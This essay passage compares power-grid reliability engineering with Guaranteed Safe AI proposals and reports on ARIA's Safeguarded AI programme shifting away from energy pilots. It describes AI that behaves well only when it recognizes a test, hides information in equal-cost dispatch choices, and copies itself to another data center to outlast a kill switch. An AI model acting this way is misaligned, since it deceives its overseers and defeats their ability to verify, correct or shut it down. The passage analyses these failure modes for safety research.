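Demand on a grid is predictable mainly because there are so many customers, not because physics determines how much power people will use. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, and they vary independently, their total demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 1 MW. An AI agent that negotiates with one person cannot rely on this averaging to predict what that person will do.

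Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling a person as a set of possible behaviors and requiring the AI's plan to be safe for all of them. Fewer plans will pass as the set gets wider. The commenter who asked about valuable work also asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology, given that advanced AI may be able to exploit it.

The verifier has to cover every possible failure, so their number matters. A grid with 10,000 pieces of equipment has 10,000 single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion combinations of three. The N-1 rule is practical because it mostly stops at single failures. An agent that can write software and hire people has no fixed set of parts to remove one at a time, and it can create situations that did not exist when someone wrote the list. A short list can still work for particular dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example,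 describe a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The protection a second safeguard adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent, but may fail together once in 1,000 if both rely on the same wrong rating. Failures on grids are only partly independent, as the disconnections in Iberia and Virginia showed.

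Copies of one AI model have the same training, so an input that misleads one copy may mislead the others, including a copy that checks the others. This could undermine the hope of one reader of Byrnes's essay that engineers could build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, using a data center full of AIs, 99.9 percent of them well behaved.

### An optimizer that can study its checker

A dispatch solver does not represent the contingency analysis or the engineers who run it, but a capable agent could learn about both. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI might recognize a test and behave well only during the test. A formal proof is harder to cheat because it has to cover every case in the model, not only the tested ones. The agent could still look for harmful actions that the specification allows.

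Critics also worry that an AI could hide information in an answer that passes every check. In dispatch, for example, suppose two identical generators at the same bus have to produce 100 MW between them, either could produce all of it, and their cost per megawatt-hour is constant. Every split costs the same and has the same effect on the grid, so an agent that chose freely among the 101 splits in whole megawatts could encode about 6.7 bits of information in its choice. With a new dispatch every five minutes, that is more than 1,900 bits a day.

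*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and declining to answer, which conveys at most one bit. For the two generators, the operator could make the correct answer unique with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a report, have too many acceptable answers for this to work.

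### Recovering from a failure

Dalrymple counts at least eight deaths from the Iberian blackout. But operators generally restore power within hours or days, and regulators can then change the rules. An AI agent's mistakes may also be reversible, as when software restores an earlier version of a file. Byrnes, however, is mainly concerned about a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

Engineers can make more failures recoverable by pairing an advanced controller with a simpler one that they trust. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. A verifier checks whether the trusted controller could still return the system to safety after the advanced controller's next few steps. If not, the trusted controller takes over immediately. The verifier therefore does not have to prove that the advanced controller will be safe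 forever.

This resembles corrective security, with the trusted controller carrying out the planned action after a failure. A general agent would need a backup that could undo whatever the agent had done, but some actions, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone.

### Who can stop the optimizer?

Grid operators have the authority to change the output of power stations and cut off customers. That authority helps only if they use it in time, and in New York in 1977 the operator delayed too long. Operators also cannot turn dispatch off, because customers always need power. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where a system that disables the main controller also needs a trustworthy backup to take over.

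Anton Troynikov suggested in a reply to Byrnes that engineers set limits on the measurable resources a general agent can use, such as electricity and computing power. He also proposed a switch, isolated from any network, that could cut power to the data center running the AI. Engineers could make the switch very reliable because it is much simpler than the agent. It would not be enough if the agent had already copied itself to another data center.

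Each part of a grid also has an operator with legal authority over it, so a power company cannot avoid the N-1 rule by choosing a different solver. No comparable body decides which AI systems may run. A company can put its own AI behind a verifier, but a competitor might not, and anyone with enough computing power can run an openly released model without one.

### What happened to ARIA's energy projects?

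ARIA changed direction partly because such checks are hard to make universal. It had set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme partly to show that a gatekeeper could work in a safety-critical industry. Its August 2024 call offered £5.4 million to about ten pilot teams and listed real-time power dispatch as a possible application. In a second phase, ARIA planned to spend about £8 million more on two to four teams, who would build a proof of concept and then a usable product. It hoped that an operator in some industry would be using the result by 2028.

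ARIA canceled that second phase in early 2026. In November 2025, it had separately stopped selecting a team to develop the program's machine learning, a decision announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple explained that frontier AI models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The announcement widened the program's tools beyond the control of physical systems but did not cancel the energy applications.

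ARIA later decided not to go ahead with the planned second call for "cyber-physical applications", according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The pilots could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA would consider extending a few. The page reports no problem with the energy pilots. ARIA explains there that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the program had been wrong to suppose that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release such systems, and now considered cybersecurity more urgent.

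In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also expects that as AI gets better at finding proofs, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, since a proof is only as good as these. Grid operators face the same problem with their ratings and relay settings.

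The revised thesis still lists energy dispatch as a possible later use, and Ammann leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, the program's final year. For now, ARIA is inviting proposals only for cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.
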